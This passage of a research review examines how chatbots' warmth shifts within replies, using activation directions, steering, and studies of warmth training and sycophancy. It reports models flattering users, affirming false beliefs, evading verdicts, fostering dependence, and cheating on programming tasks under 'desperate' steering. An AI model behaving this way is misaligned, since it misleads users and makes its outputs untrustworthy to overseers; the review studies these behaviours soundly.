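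Newer models have replaced all six in the template study, and there seems to be no direct test of whether their replies follow the same order. The closest evidence comes from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Luna to Reddit posts. Some posters were venting and others wanted advice. Each of three soothing behaviours, such as validating feelings, appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, and each of three reframing behaviours, such as offering another interpretation, appeared in 68% to 85%. This newer model therefore also combines comfort with more analytical content, but the figures describe whole replies and don't show which came first. Replies to venting were noticeably more soothing than replies to requests for advice, which suggests that the user's aim affects the mixture.

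### Analytical questions

The café question is largely about money, so a supportive reply to a distressed person is a poor baseline for the reply to it. A search in December 2026 found no study that labels the parts of chatbots' replies to analytical questions and reports where the warm parts fall.

The method would carry over fairly easily. *Argument Collapse* (2026) uses a similar one on opinion essays, labelling what each paragraph does and keeping the labels in order. If a paragraph concedes a point before stating its thesis, for example, the concession is recorded first. But the essays aren't replies to a user, and the labels don't cover warmth.

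Some evidence suggests that chatbots also use friendly acknowledgement outside emotional support. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports that acknowledgements and restatements made up 34.1% of an interviewing chatbot's turns. They often included an evaluation, such as "Those are great examples". This figure describes the mix of turns across an interview, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot's tone changed within a single turn.

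Vennemeyer and colleagues' work on praise is closer to the café case because it includes questions about maths, chemistry and economics. They distinguish praise for the person, for the person's reasoning and for the answer. Their sentence ratings could also show whether praise tends to come before or after the analysis. That would be a first, indirect sign of whether replies to analytical questions tend to end in a friendlier tone than they begin.

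## Reading tone from the model's internal activity

Researchers can read a model's internal activity at every token, so these readings could show a change of tone more precisely than scores for whole sentences do. They look for a direction in that activity along which a trait such as warmth rises or falls, then measure the activity along it at each token of a reply. Researchers have plotted some of Claude's output this way, and a few plots show warmth appearing late or fading early. The plots are hand-picked examples, though, and researchers haven't settled how closely any of these directions corresponds to warmth.

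### Finding a direction

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the list has 3,072 numbers. To find a direction for warmth, a researcher would:

1. Collect many warm texts and many detached ones.
2. Run the model on all of them, record the numbers from one layer and average them over each group.
3. Subtract the detached average from the warm average. The result is the direction, which many papers call a vector.
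4. Run the model on a new reply and measure how far each token's activity lies along the direction. This step is projection.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with two invented numbers per token. If the warm texts average (5, 6) and the detached ones (2, 2), the direction is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The projection of a token's activity *h* onto a direction *v* is:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

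A token with activity (4, 3) has a projection of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5, or 4.8. A token with activity (3, −1) has a projection of (9 − 4) / 5, or 1, so it is less warm by this measure. Some studies also divide by the length of *h* to get the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on how strong the activity is.

The subtraction matters because most of the activity is the same for any text. When Bollepally and colleagues averaged Llama's activity over descriptions of ten kinds of emotional situation, the averages had cosine similarities above 0.99. The emotions became distinguishable only after the researchers subtracted the overall average.

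Subtraction also keeps unwanted differences between the texts. If the warm texts discuss feelings and the detached ones discuss budgets, the direction will partly measure topic, and the café reply will seem to warm up as soon as it stops discussing money. Pairs of texts with the same content but different tones would avoid most of this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues used such pairs in their warmth training.

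A researcher can also use a direction to steer the model, by adding a multiple of it to the model's activity as the model writes. Projection shows only that some activity accompanies warm text. If adding more of that activity makes replies warmer, the activity probably helps produce the warmth. But steering can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, and a strong enough push garbles the text. A steering effect therefore doesn't show how much the activity matters in an ordinary reply.

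### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and co-authors, automated much of this procedure. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), by Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, the method turns a description of a trait into contrasting replies, filters them and extracts a direction. Lu and colleagues credit *Persona Vectors* with showing that such directions can be used to monitor and steer traits, including sycophancy, and to detect changes in a model's character after further training.

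Lu and colleagues then applied a similar method to 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions for each role. The researchers averaged the activity over all the tokens of the replies that fitted the role, then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its default persona.

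The axis measures closeness to the default persona, which is different from warmth. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards the default end, while ghosts and bards lie towards the other. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default. In Qwen, a less prominent dimension seemed to run from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and robots, which seems closer to warmth. Llama's corresponding dimension only partly resembled it, and Gemma's hardly did.

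The researchers had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, to see how personas change across a conversation. The three models stayed near their default personas when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from them in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages that led to drift included those in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability or demanded that the model reflect on its own nature.

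The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis fairly well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77. It hardly predicted the change from the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10. Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on what the user has just written. The R² for the change is low partly because the change also depends on the previous reply's position, which may not be clear from the latest message.

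None of these figures can show a shift within a reply, because each position is averaged over the reply's tokens. The average would look the same whether the café user's hopes affected the whole reply or only its ending.

The study suggests that a model can still support a user when a harmful kind of closeness is removed. In one conversation, Qwen drifted so far that it promised an increasingly isolated user "I will be with you forever". The researchers replayed the user's messages and raised each token's projection whenever it fell below a set minimum. Qwen still offered emotional support, but it also encouraged the user to connect with other people.

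### The "loving" direction in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that correspond to 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the activity from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionless dialogues.

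"Loving" is probably the closest of the 171 to warmth, but the match is loose because the stories are about characters who love a partner, a child or a neighbour's dog, while warmth in a chatbot's reply is care for the reader. Activity along this direction makes tokens such as "loved" and "treasure" more likely, and "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly" less likely. The opposite of "loving" therefore somewhat resembles both detachment and doubt.

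The emotion directions respond to meaning as well as to individual words. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which a user reports taking a dose of a painkiller. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, activity along the "afraid" direction increased and activity along the "calm" direction decreased, although only the number in the message changed.

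"Loving" tends to rise before the reply begins. The researchers measured it at the colon that introduces the chatbot's turn, which is the last token before the model's first word. In all eight messages they used, on subjects ranging from being fired after fifteen years to the discovery of ancient edible honey, "loving" was substantially higher at that colon than at the end of the user's message. Because the rise occurred even with the honey message, some preparation for warmth may be a default rather than a reaction to distress.

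The activity at the colon also predicted how the reply would open. Its correlation with the average activity over the reply's first 20 tokens was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the activity at the end of the user's message. But the café reply would still be in its first sentence after 20 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the activity at the colon predicts a warm ending several sentences later.

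The measurement depends on how the researchers extract the direction. When they extracted directions from dialogues instead of stories, the two versions responded similarly to a set of emotional messages for most emotions, with an average R² of 0.66, but agreement was much lower for "loving" and "calm". A study of warmth would therefore need to check that its results hold with more than one version of the direction.

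The measurement also depends on which layer it comes from. In one test, a user says that a marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. During the description, the early layers hardly distinguished the two cases, but the late layers did. Measuring tone from an early layer might therefore be little better than counting emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements about two-thirds of the way through the model.

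### Following a text token by token

The researchers' plots colour each token by its activity along a direction. The scale runs from −1 to 1 and is adjusted to the strongest emotional activity in each transcript. The colours can therefore show a rise or fall within one transcript, but the same shade may represent different amounts of activity in another.

In the simplest example, a user writes that everything is terrible. The model's internal activity for "loving" rises before the reply and continues during it, especially on phrases such as "I'm sorry". The reply is warm throughout, with no obvious shift in tone.

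In the example most like the café reply, a user sends a confused mixture of technical terms. "Loving" is below zero for most of the text that follows, where the tone is businesslike, and turns positive at the end. However, this text seems to be Claude's reasoning about how to answer, not the message the user would read. The warm part includes "Try to understand what they're actually working with", which a count of markers would miss because it has no "you" and no affectionate words.

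Other examples start warm and cool down. In one, a user believes that a late grandfather communicates by flickering the lights. "Loving" is strongest at the start of the reply, where Claude says that the user is finding comfort in a meaningful pattern. It falls as Claude begins to disagree, with "Our brains are incredibly good at finding patterns". Claude's replies about an anti-ageing routine and a return from death are similar. Gueorguieva and colleagues found the same order in supportive replies, where acknowledgement usually comes before advice.

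A late turn towards concern may also occur along a direction other than "loving", so someone tracking only "loving" might miss it. When a user asks whether it is safe to mix cocaine and alcohol, the "afraid" direction is active while Claude lists the medical risks. The "desperate" direction is low while Claude gives the facts and high at the end, where Claude encourages the user to contact a healthcare provider or a helpline.

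These examples show what can happen but not how often. For each emotion, the researchers ranked more than 6,000 test transcripts by average activity and chose a few of the top fifty to describe. Estimating how common late warmth is would require a random sample of replies.

Even a clear rise in "loving" doesn't mean that Claude has become warmer towards the user, because the emotion directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. Anthropic explains that when Claude writes a story, the directions follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own when the story ends. An otherwise dry reply that quoted an affectionate grandmother would probably show a rise too.

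Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal of a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or unrelated to the subject. It did well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form this method misses. For now, there is no good reason to think warmth at the end of one reply reflects a mood that will carry over to the next.

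### Steering Claude towards and away from "loving"

The same researchers steered Claude during a test of sycophancy. Adding activity along the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made its replies more sycophantic. Subtracting it made them less sycophantic but harsher, meaning needlessly critical or negative. Adding activity along the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" direction also made replies harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

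One example is a user who claims to have painted a flood six months before it happened and is now scared to paint disasters. The strengths in the table are fractions of the typical size of the model's activity, so 0.1 is a push of one tenth of that size.

| Steering | Verdict on the user's claim | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably coincidence | Mostly analytical, with some reassurance near the end |
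| "Loving", +0.1 | Treats the paintings as a gift | Warm throughout, ending with a yellow heart |
| "Loving", −0.1 | Probably coincidence or faulty memory | Blunt, with no reassurance |
| "Calm", −0.1 | A mental breakdown | Swearing and capital letters |

The unsteered reply is a real example of the café pattern. It gives several reasons for doubt, then adds "The fear you're feeling is real and worth addressing" and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety, without changing its verdict. Subtracting "loving" removed the reassurance and left the verdict much the same, while adding "loving" changed both. This comparison uses only one reply per condition, but it fits the broader result.

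The reason adding "loving" changes the verdict is less clear. Warmth itself might make the model more agreeable, or the direction might combine warmth with a lack of scepticism, which would fit its effect on words such as "supposedly". Steering changes both at once, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Using a purer direction for warmth might make that possible. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and agreement, which suggests that such distinctions can be made.

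A model can tell users something unwelcome while activity along "loving" is high. In one example, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because the chatbot understands them better. "Loving" was highly active in Claude both before and after post-training. The post-trained model replied "yes, I'm concerned about what you're describing" and called the user's isolation a warning sign.

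Internal activity can also affect behaviour without showing in the tone. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Steering along the "desperate" direction raised the rate of cheating from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. In one transcript with added desperation, Claude cheated without any visible sign of emotion. A projection therefore can't replace reading the reply when measuring its tone.

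### Matching an emotion and being warm

Bollepally and colleagues' study of Llama 3.2 3B is closer to a systematic measurement within replies. They built directions for ten emotions, including fury, fear and gratitude, from 400 descriptions of each. A classifier using the model's activity identified the emotion in new descriptions 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for one using only word frequencies and 10% for guessing. So the activity contains some information about emotion beyond word choice, but not much.

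The researchers then compared 200 users' messages with the model's replies. Average cosine similarity to the user's emotion was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies, and was lower for the reply in 77% of the pairs. It fell most for furious users (by 0.269) and angry users (by 0.229), and rose by 0.07 for grateful users.

A reply can match a user's anger less without being colder. If a user is furious about a dented car door, "What a stupid, careless thing to do!" would match the fury more closely than "I'm sorry, that's a rotten thing to come back to", but the second reply is warmer. With a frightened user, a steady and reassuring reply may be kinder than one that sounds frightened too. The rise for grateful users is also ambiguous, since a model that is cheerful with everyone would produce it.

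Some of the emotion labels are doubtful as well. They describe the situation behind a conversation, but the model received only the opening message, so its reply could hardly be expected to match an emotion the user hadn't yet expressed. For example, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday" is labeled "furious", and "My car broke down on my way to work yesterday" is labeled "grateful".

The study's only finding about change within replies is that the match generally weakened towards the end. The evidence for this is weak, partly because the appendix still has a placeholder where the description of the pattern and its figures should be. The prompt also asked the model to end with a 1-to-5 rating of how emotional the situation was. If the measurements included that rating, the number alone could have lowered the match.

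Sofroniew and colleagues' work suggests that a better measure might include how the model represents the user's emotion. In Claude, the directions for the current speaker's emotion are almost unrelated to those for the other speaker's. When the researchers steered a reply to "Hi, Claude" towards the other person being nervous, Claude wrote "Don't worry, I'm here to help." Part of what makes a reply sound caring may therefore be activity that represents the user's distress. Comparing the reply with the emotion the user feels could miss this.

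### Steering with roles

A direction can reduce sycophancy even if nobody built it for that purpose. Kelkar and colleagues took directions for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) from Lu and colleagues' collection. They compared them with a direction made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The researchers measured:

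sycophancy score = log [ *P*(answer that matches the user's opinion) / *P*(other answer) ]

On average, the critical roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built direction's reduction in this score in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The change in actual choices was modest. Without steering, Gemma agreed with the user 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Steering with the skeptic role lowered that rate by 9.6 percentage points, and the purpose-built direction lowered it by 8.9.

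The 98% result for Qwen is weaker than it looks, because random directions of the same strength also reduced its score. Ten random directions reduced it by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The reductions from the critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than that average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. Some of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

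The questions also measure agreement more than sycophancy. Philosophers still disagree about many such questions, so a model that sides with the user isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence. A separate check used 16 true or false factual claims. Qwen gave the correct fact every time, both without steering and with the Skeptic or Judge direction, so those two roles didn't make it contradict everything.

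More agreeable roles didn't reliably have the opposite effect. In Gemma, steering towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator changed the score only slightly and inconsistently. This is weak evidence against the idea that any friendly persona makes a model more sycophantic. The Qwen results don't help test this idea, because the tuning procedure had selected steering away from two of the three roles, and the third made the model repeat itself endlessly.

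In one of the paper's examples, a user writes as the philosopher John Locke and asks Gemma to evaluate his views. Without steering, the reply begins "Mr. Locke, it's an honor" and goes on to agree with him. With the Skeptic direction, the reply includes "I must respectfully disagree". Steering changed the wording, but when Gemma had to choose between the two fixed answers, its choice was the same with and without steering. The study's main measurement is taken at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, so it can't show a shift in tone within a reply.

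### A possible test of the café reply

Researchers can steer just part of a reply. In an experiment on Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues steered only the tokens that described certain activities. The same technique could help show where a warm ending comes from. A researcher could subtract "loving" while the chatbot writes the café arithmetic, then stop steering and let it finish the reply.

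If the ending was colder than usual, activity during the arithmetic had probably helped prepare the warmth. If the ending stayed just as warm, the warmth more likely arose when the tone shifted, perhaps because the model drew again on what the user had written about the café. The researcher would need to repeat this over many replies and compare the results with those from random directions of the same strength. Outsiders could run the test on open models such as Llama, but only Anthropic could run it on Claude.

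## Whether warmth brings sycophancy with it

A chatbot that turns warm at the end of a reply may keep its verdict or soften it along with the tone. Researchers disagree about how closely warmth and sycophancy are linked. Their studies score whole replies or whole conversations, so none directly shows what happens to a verdict when the tone changes partway through a reply, but their methods can be adapted to test this.

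### Two views

On the first view, warmth is a style, and a chatbot can adopt it without changing its position. A doctor can deliver a bad diagnosis kindly without changing it, and Isley and colleagues' model made Reddit comments more generous while almost always keeping the verdict. If a chatbot gives in whenever it is being nice, its training is at fault, and developers could fix that without making it less warm.

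On the second view, models learn warmth and agreement together. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm wording and agreement often appear together in the text that models learn from. The people who rate replies during training may also prefer a pleasant reply to a correct one. Making a model warmer would then make it more likely to agree with users, even if nobody intended that.

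Both views could be right, because the first is about what is possible and the second is about what happens by default. A better test of the second view is to make a model warmer and then let it answer questions itself. Rewriting a finished comment can't settle whether that view is right, because the comment already contains a verdict to preserve.

### The warmth-training experiment

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) published the final version of their warmth-training study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in *Nature* in April. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten replies.

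The original and warm versions of each model answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. These are substantial increases, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives the example of the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the claim a hoax, but a warm one might respond that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

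To test for sycophancy, the researchers added users' false beliefs to the questions. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the original models', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. But it was already about 7 points higher when the user expressed no belief, so only the other 4 or 5 points suggest extra sycophancy. The researchers' claim that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs seems to count both this sycophancy and ordinary inaccuracy.

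The effect also varied a lot between models. This table, from the Ibrahim and colleagues preprint of 2025, shows how many percentage points higher the warm version's error rate was:

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
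| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Sadness alone made the gap much wider in three models and narrower in the other two. A false belief alone widened it in three models and narrowed it slightly in Llama-70B and Mistral-Small. The averages support a link between warmth training and sycophancy, but the link's strength varies by model.

The table also helps explain why the study's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points when the average is 7.4. Of the 90 combinations of model, emotional or social context, and belief in the preprint, about a third have a gap of at least 10 points. Most of these are in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, while GPT-4o's gaps are all below 10. The largest gap is 27.5, but each figure pools the four tasks, so the gap on a single task could be larger. The range therefore describes the worse cases, though the phrase "up to 30% less accurate", which Rocher, Ibrahim and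 Hafner (2026) used to announce the study, is easy to mistake for a typical result.

The preprint and the *Nature* article report the same main averages. Both give a gap of 11.9 points for sad users, but the preprint compares it with a baseline of 6.8 and says the gap nearly doubled, while the article uses a baseline of 7.4 and reports a 60% increase. The article also adds GPT-4o to two of the control experiments and has a more cautious title, in which warmth "can reduce" accuracy.

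### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain. To check for this, the researchers also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same replies, written to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore probably not enough by itself to cause the damage in those three models.

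The cold replies also help rule out mistakes in the training data. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced them by stripping the friendly language from the warm replies. If the warm rewriting had introduced factual errors, the cold replies would probably have kept most of them.

But cold training isn't a neutral comparison. In the preprint, it made Llama-70B 4 to 8 points more accurate, perhaps because the model learned to be more direct. Some of the difference between warm and cold models may therefore exist because cold training improved accuracy. The researchers didn't train models on the original, unrewritten replies, which would have been a neutral control. They also didn't train cold versions of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small.

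Several other explanations look unlikely. Adjusting for reply length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests at rates similar to the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics tests. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

To test whether fine-tuning was the only cause of the drop in accuracy, the researchers then asked for warmth in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, without any further training. In the preprint, the warm prompt raised Qwen-32B's error rate by 4 points on plain questions and 9 points when the user stated a false belief, but Llama-70B became more accurate in 15 of 18 conditions. It became less accurate in the other three, which all combined a false belief with anger, sadness or high stakes and are some of the situations where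 sycophancy is most likely.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about warm wording. GPT-4o's instructions for the warm rewriting were to validate users' feelings and reassure them, so the models learned these habits along with a friendly tone. The grading was also lenient, because GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it contained the right information. A reply that gave the right answer and then blurred it with a warm ending would usually pass.

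In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim says, "I don't think the takeaway is 'warmth is bad'".

### A replication with the missing control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the training data kept the original replies, and another used Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions to make them warmer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests:

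| Model and test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original replies lowered test performance about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and varied, and the tests, which mostly consist of single factual questions.

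This is a serious objection to blaming warmth for the errors of small models. It is weaker for the larger models in the *Nature* study, which performed almost as well after cold training on similar conversations as they had before. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and didn't train any model that large.

The replication also provides little evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before the extra training, the three models resisted the user's opinion on only 4% to 6% of the sycophancy questions, so they could hardly have become more sycophantic.

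The results of a second experiment by Shi and colleagues agree with the *Nature* study more than their paper's title suggests. The researchers trained the same models on 4,803 examples that were more like the tests. Training on only warm replies changed accuracy little on most tests, but it lowered scores on a test of honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points in all three models. When the tone of the training replies varied by subject, with firm replies to users seeking agreement, honesty scores fell less in two models and rose by 20 points in the third. However, GPT-4o wrote the two sets of replies separately, so they may differ in content as well as tone.

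The researchers also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. Honesty under pressure improved in all six models they tested, and resistance to sycophancy rose slightly. This is roughly the opposite of Ibrahim and colleagues' result for sad users, so emotional messages don't always make a model more agreeable.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

If warmth and sycophancy go together, they might be the same thing inside the model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, the 2025 study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this, although it tested praise and agreement rather than warmth. It distinguishes three behaviours, using *c* for the user's claim, *y* for the model's answer and *y\** for the correct answer:

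- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a false claim (*y* = *c*, but *c* ≠ *y\**).
- **Genuine agreement:** the model repeats a true claim (*y* = *c* = *y\**).
- **Sycophantic praise:** the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true.

The researchers created examples in which agreement, correctness and praise varied independently, then found a direction for each behaviour using the usual method of subtracting one average from another.

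In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07 (0 means unrelated), though it rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both. So the model seems to represent agreeing with something true differently from agreeing with something false, even when its answers take the same form.

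Steering showed that the directions also affect behaviour. Adding activity along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers of Qwen3-30B. The larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

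Training can change several behaviours at once even when each has its own direction. Suppose agreement lies along the direction (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1). Steering along (1, 0) changes only agreement. But replies that both agree and praise differ from ordinary ones by something like (1, 1), so a model trained to imitate them does more of both. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly argue that earlier steering methods succeeded because a direction built from mixed examples of sycophancy overlaps with the direction for each kind.

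The same reasoning could apply to warmth. If warm training replies also tend to validate and reassure, a model may learn warmth, validation and reassurance together, even if it represents them separately. But Vennemeyer and colleagues tested neither warmth nor emotional validation, so it is still unknown whether warmth can be separated as cleanly. Steering Claude towards "loving" doesn't settle the question, because that direction may itself mix these traits.

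### Judging a stranger and judging the user

A reply about quitting a job can't be checked against a correct answer, so a researcher needs another way to find out what the model would say without pressure to please. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared how seven models judged the same Reddit post when they were commenting on an unnamed narrator or anonymous poster and when the post arrived as the user's own message.

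The first set of 200 posts came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the narrator at fault in 94% of them. When the same posts came from the user, it dropped 27.7% of those criticisms, the lowest rate of the seven models. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama, for example, criticised the user in only about one of the 25 posts where it had cleared the narrator.

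These figures probably overstate sycophancy. The researchers asked the model for an opinion of the narrator, but gave it the user's post without any instruction, so it may have left out some criticism because no one asked for it. The label "not at fault" also covered any reply that assigned no blame, so a reply that dropped the criticism could have either approved of the user's conduct or said nothing about fault.

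The test of emotional context avoids the first problem, because the model receives the user's post both times and only the description of the user's mood changes. Telling the models that the user had been lonely lately increased the rate of dropped criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress increased it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points. Joy also had an effect, so the models didn't drop criticism only for users who seemed fragile.

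Claude changed little when the system prompt described the user's mood, but when users mentioned their distress themselves, the rate at which it dropped criticism rose by 16 points.

On a second set of 400 posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, the models often avoided disagreeing with the user by giving no verdict, which Li, Menon and colleagues call *evasive sycophancy*. When the user was in a negative mood, the models' disagreement mostly turned into neutrality rather than agreement. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that became neutral rose by 63 points, although GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 posts.

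Models may avoid a verdict by responding to the least controversial part of a post, restating the opinion and calling the issue complex, asking a question that changes the subject, or talking about the user's feelings instead of the opinion. In one example, a juror kept quiet about knowing the defendant and pushed for a conviction. The model called this "highly unethical" when judging the narrator, but when the post came from a user who had been sad lately, it said, "It's natural to have feelings about the outcome."

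The researchers also measured the tone of the replies to the unpopular opinions. Emotional language was strongest in replies that took no stance and weakest in those that agreed. This suggests that a check for sycophancy in warm replies should look for a missing stance as well as for agreement. Each score covers a whole reply, so the scores don't show whether the stance disappeared where the tone became warmer.

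### Asking for both honesty and warmth

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, provide the most recent evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy without making a chatbot cold. They tested eight current models in conversations with five messages from a simulated user and five replies. A model judge gave each conversation one score for sycophancy and another for how well the chatbot acknowledged what the user had shared, basing both on the worst reply.

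With an ordinary prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced this sharply but often made the replies cold. The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. The results for two of them were:

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Acknowledgement failures |
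|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both | 24.9% | under 2% |
| GPT-6-Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra, both | 8.2% | under 2% |

The combined prompt reduced sycophancy by more than half in these two models, and they still acknowledged users' feelings. This supports the view that a chatbot can be warm without changing its stance. But sycophancy remained higher than with the accuracy prompt, so there may still be some trade-off. The researchers also tuned the combined prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

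### A test for the café reply

A test based on these designs, described below, could show whether a shift to warmth within a reply is only a change in style. The test is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tried it.

In the café example, the user asked whether to quit a job. The reply calculates that the savings would last seven months but leaves the conclusion to the user. This may be tact or evasive sycophancy. Evasion becomes more likely if the same model recommends keeping the job for now when the figures belong to a stranger.

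To make the test easier to follow, suppose the arithmetic ends with a verdict: "On these figures, it's too soon to quit." A researcher would then:

1. Give a judge only the part before the shift point, and ask whether it recommends quitting, recommends waiting or gives no verdict.
2. Give the judge the whole reply in a separate request, and ask which of these verdicts it leaves the reader with.
3. Ask the chatbot the same question about a stranger who has the same figures and the same hopes, and have the judge classify those replies too.
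4. Repeat all this with many replies, because a single one could change its verdict by chance.

The question about the stranger must be as direct a request for a verdict as the user's was. Otherwise the comparison would have the same weakness as Li, Menon and colleagues' first result.

Here are three invented endings, assuming that the chatbot consistently tells the stranger to wait:

| Ending | Verdict before the shift | Verdict by the end | Result |
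|---|---|---|---|
| "I can tell how much this café means to you, and I'm sorry the numbers aren't kinder. I'd still keep the job for now." | Wait | Wait | Change of style only |
| "I can tell how much this café means to you. There are many ways to see a decision like this, and only you can know when you're ready." | Wait | None | Evasive sycophancy |
| "I can tell how much this café means to you, and dreams like this don't wait. Trust yourself and hand in your notice." | Wait | Quit | Sycophantic reversal |

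All three endings begin with the same warm words, so they would probably score similarly on a measure of tone. The second is the easiest to miss because it contains no false statement, and a lenient judge might pass the reply because the correct verdict still appears earlier.

Comparing the verdict before and after the shift can miss sycophancy that is there from the start. A reply could recommend quitting throughout, and only a comparison with replies about the stranger would show that this was sycophantic. That sycophancy would be unrelated to the tone shift. A chatbot might also make its verdict less clear by the end of a reply, whoever the reply is about. If 30 of 100 replies to the user no longer had a clear verdict by the end, and neither did 10 of 100 replies about the stranger, only the extra 20 would suggest sycophancy.

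Even then, warmth might not be the cause, since the user's hopes could affect the tone and the verdict separately. The researcher could check this by keeping the arithmetic and its verdict fixed and having the chatbot finish the reply many times, with instructions to be warm in half the runs and neutral in the rest. If the verdict disappeared more often in the warm endings, asking for warmth would be at least part of the cause.

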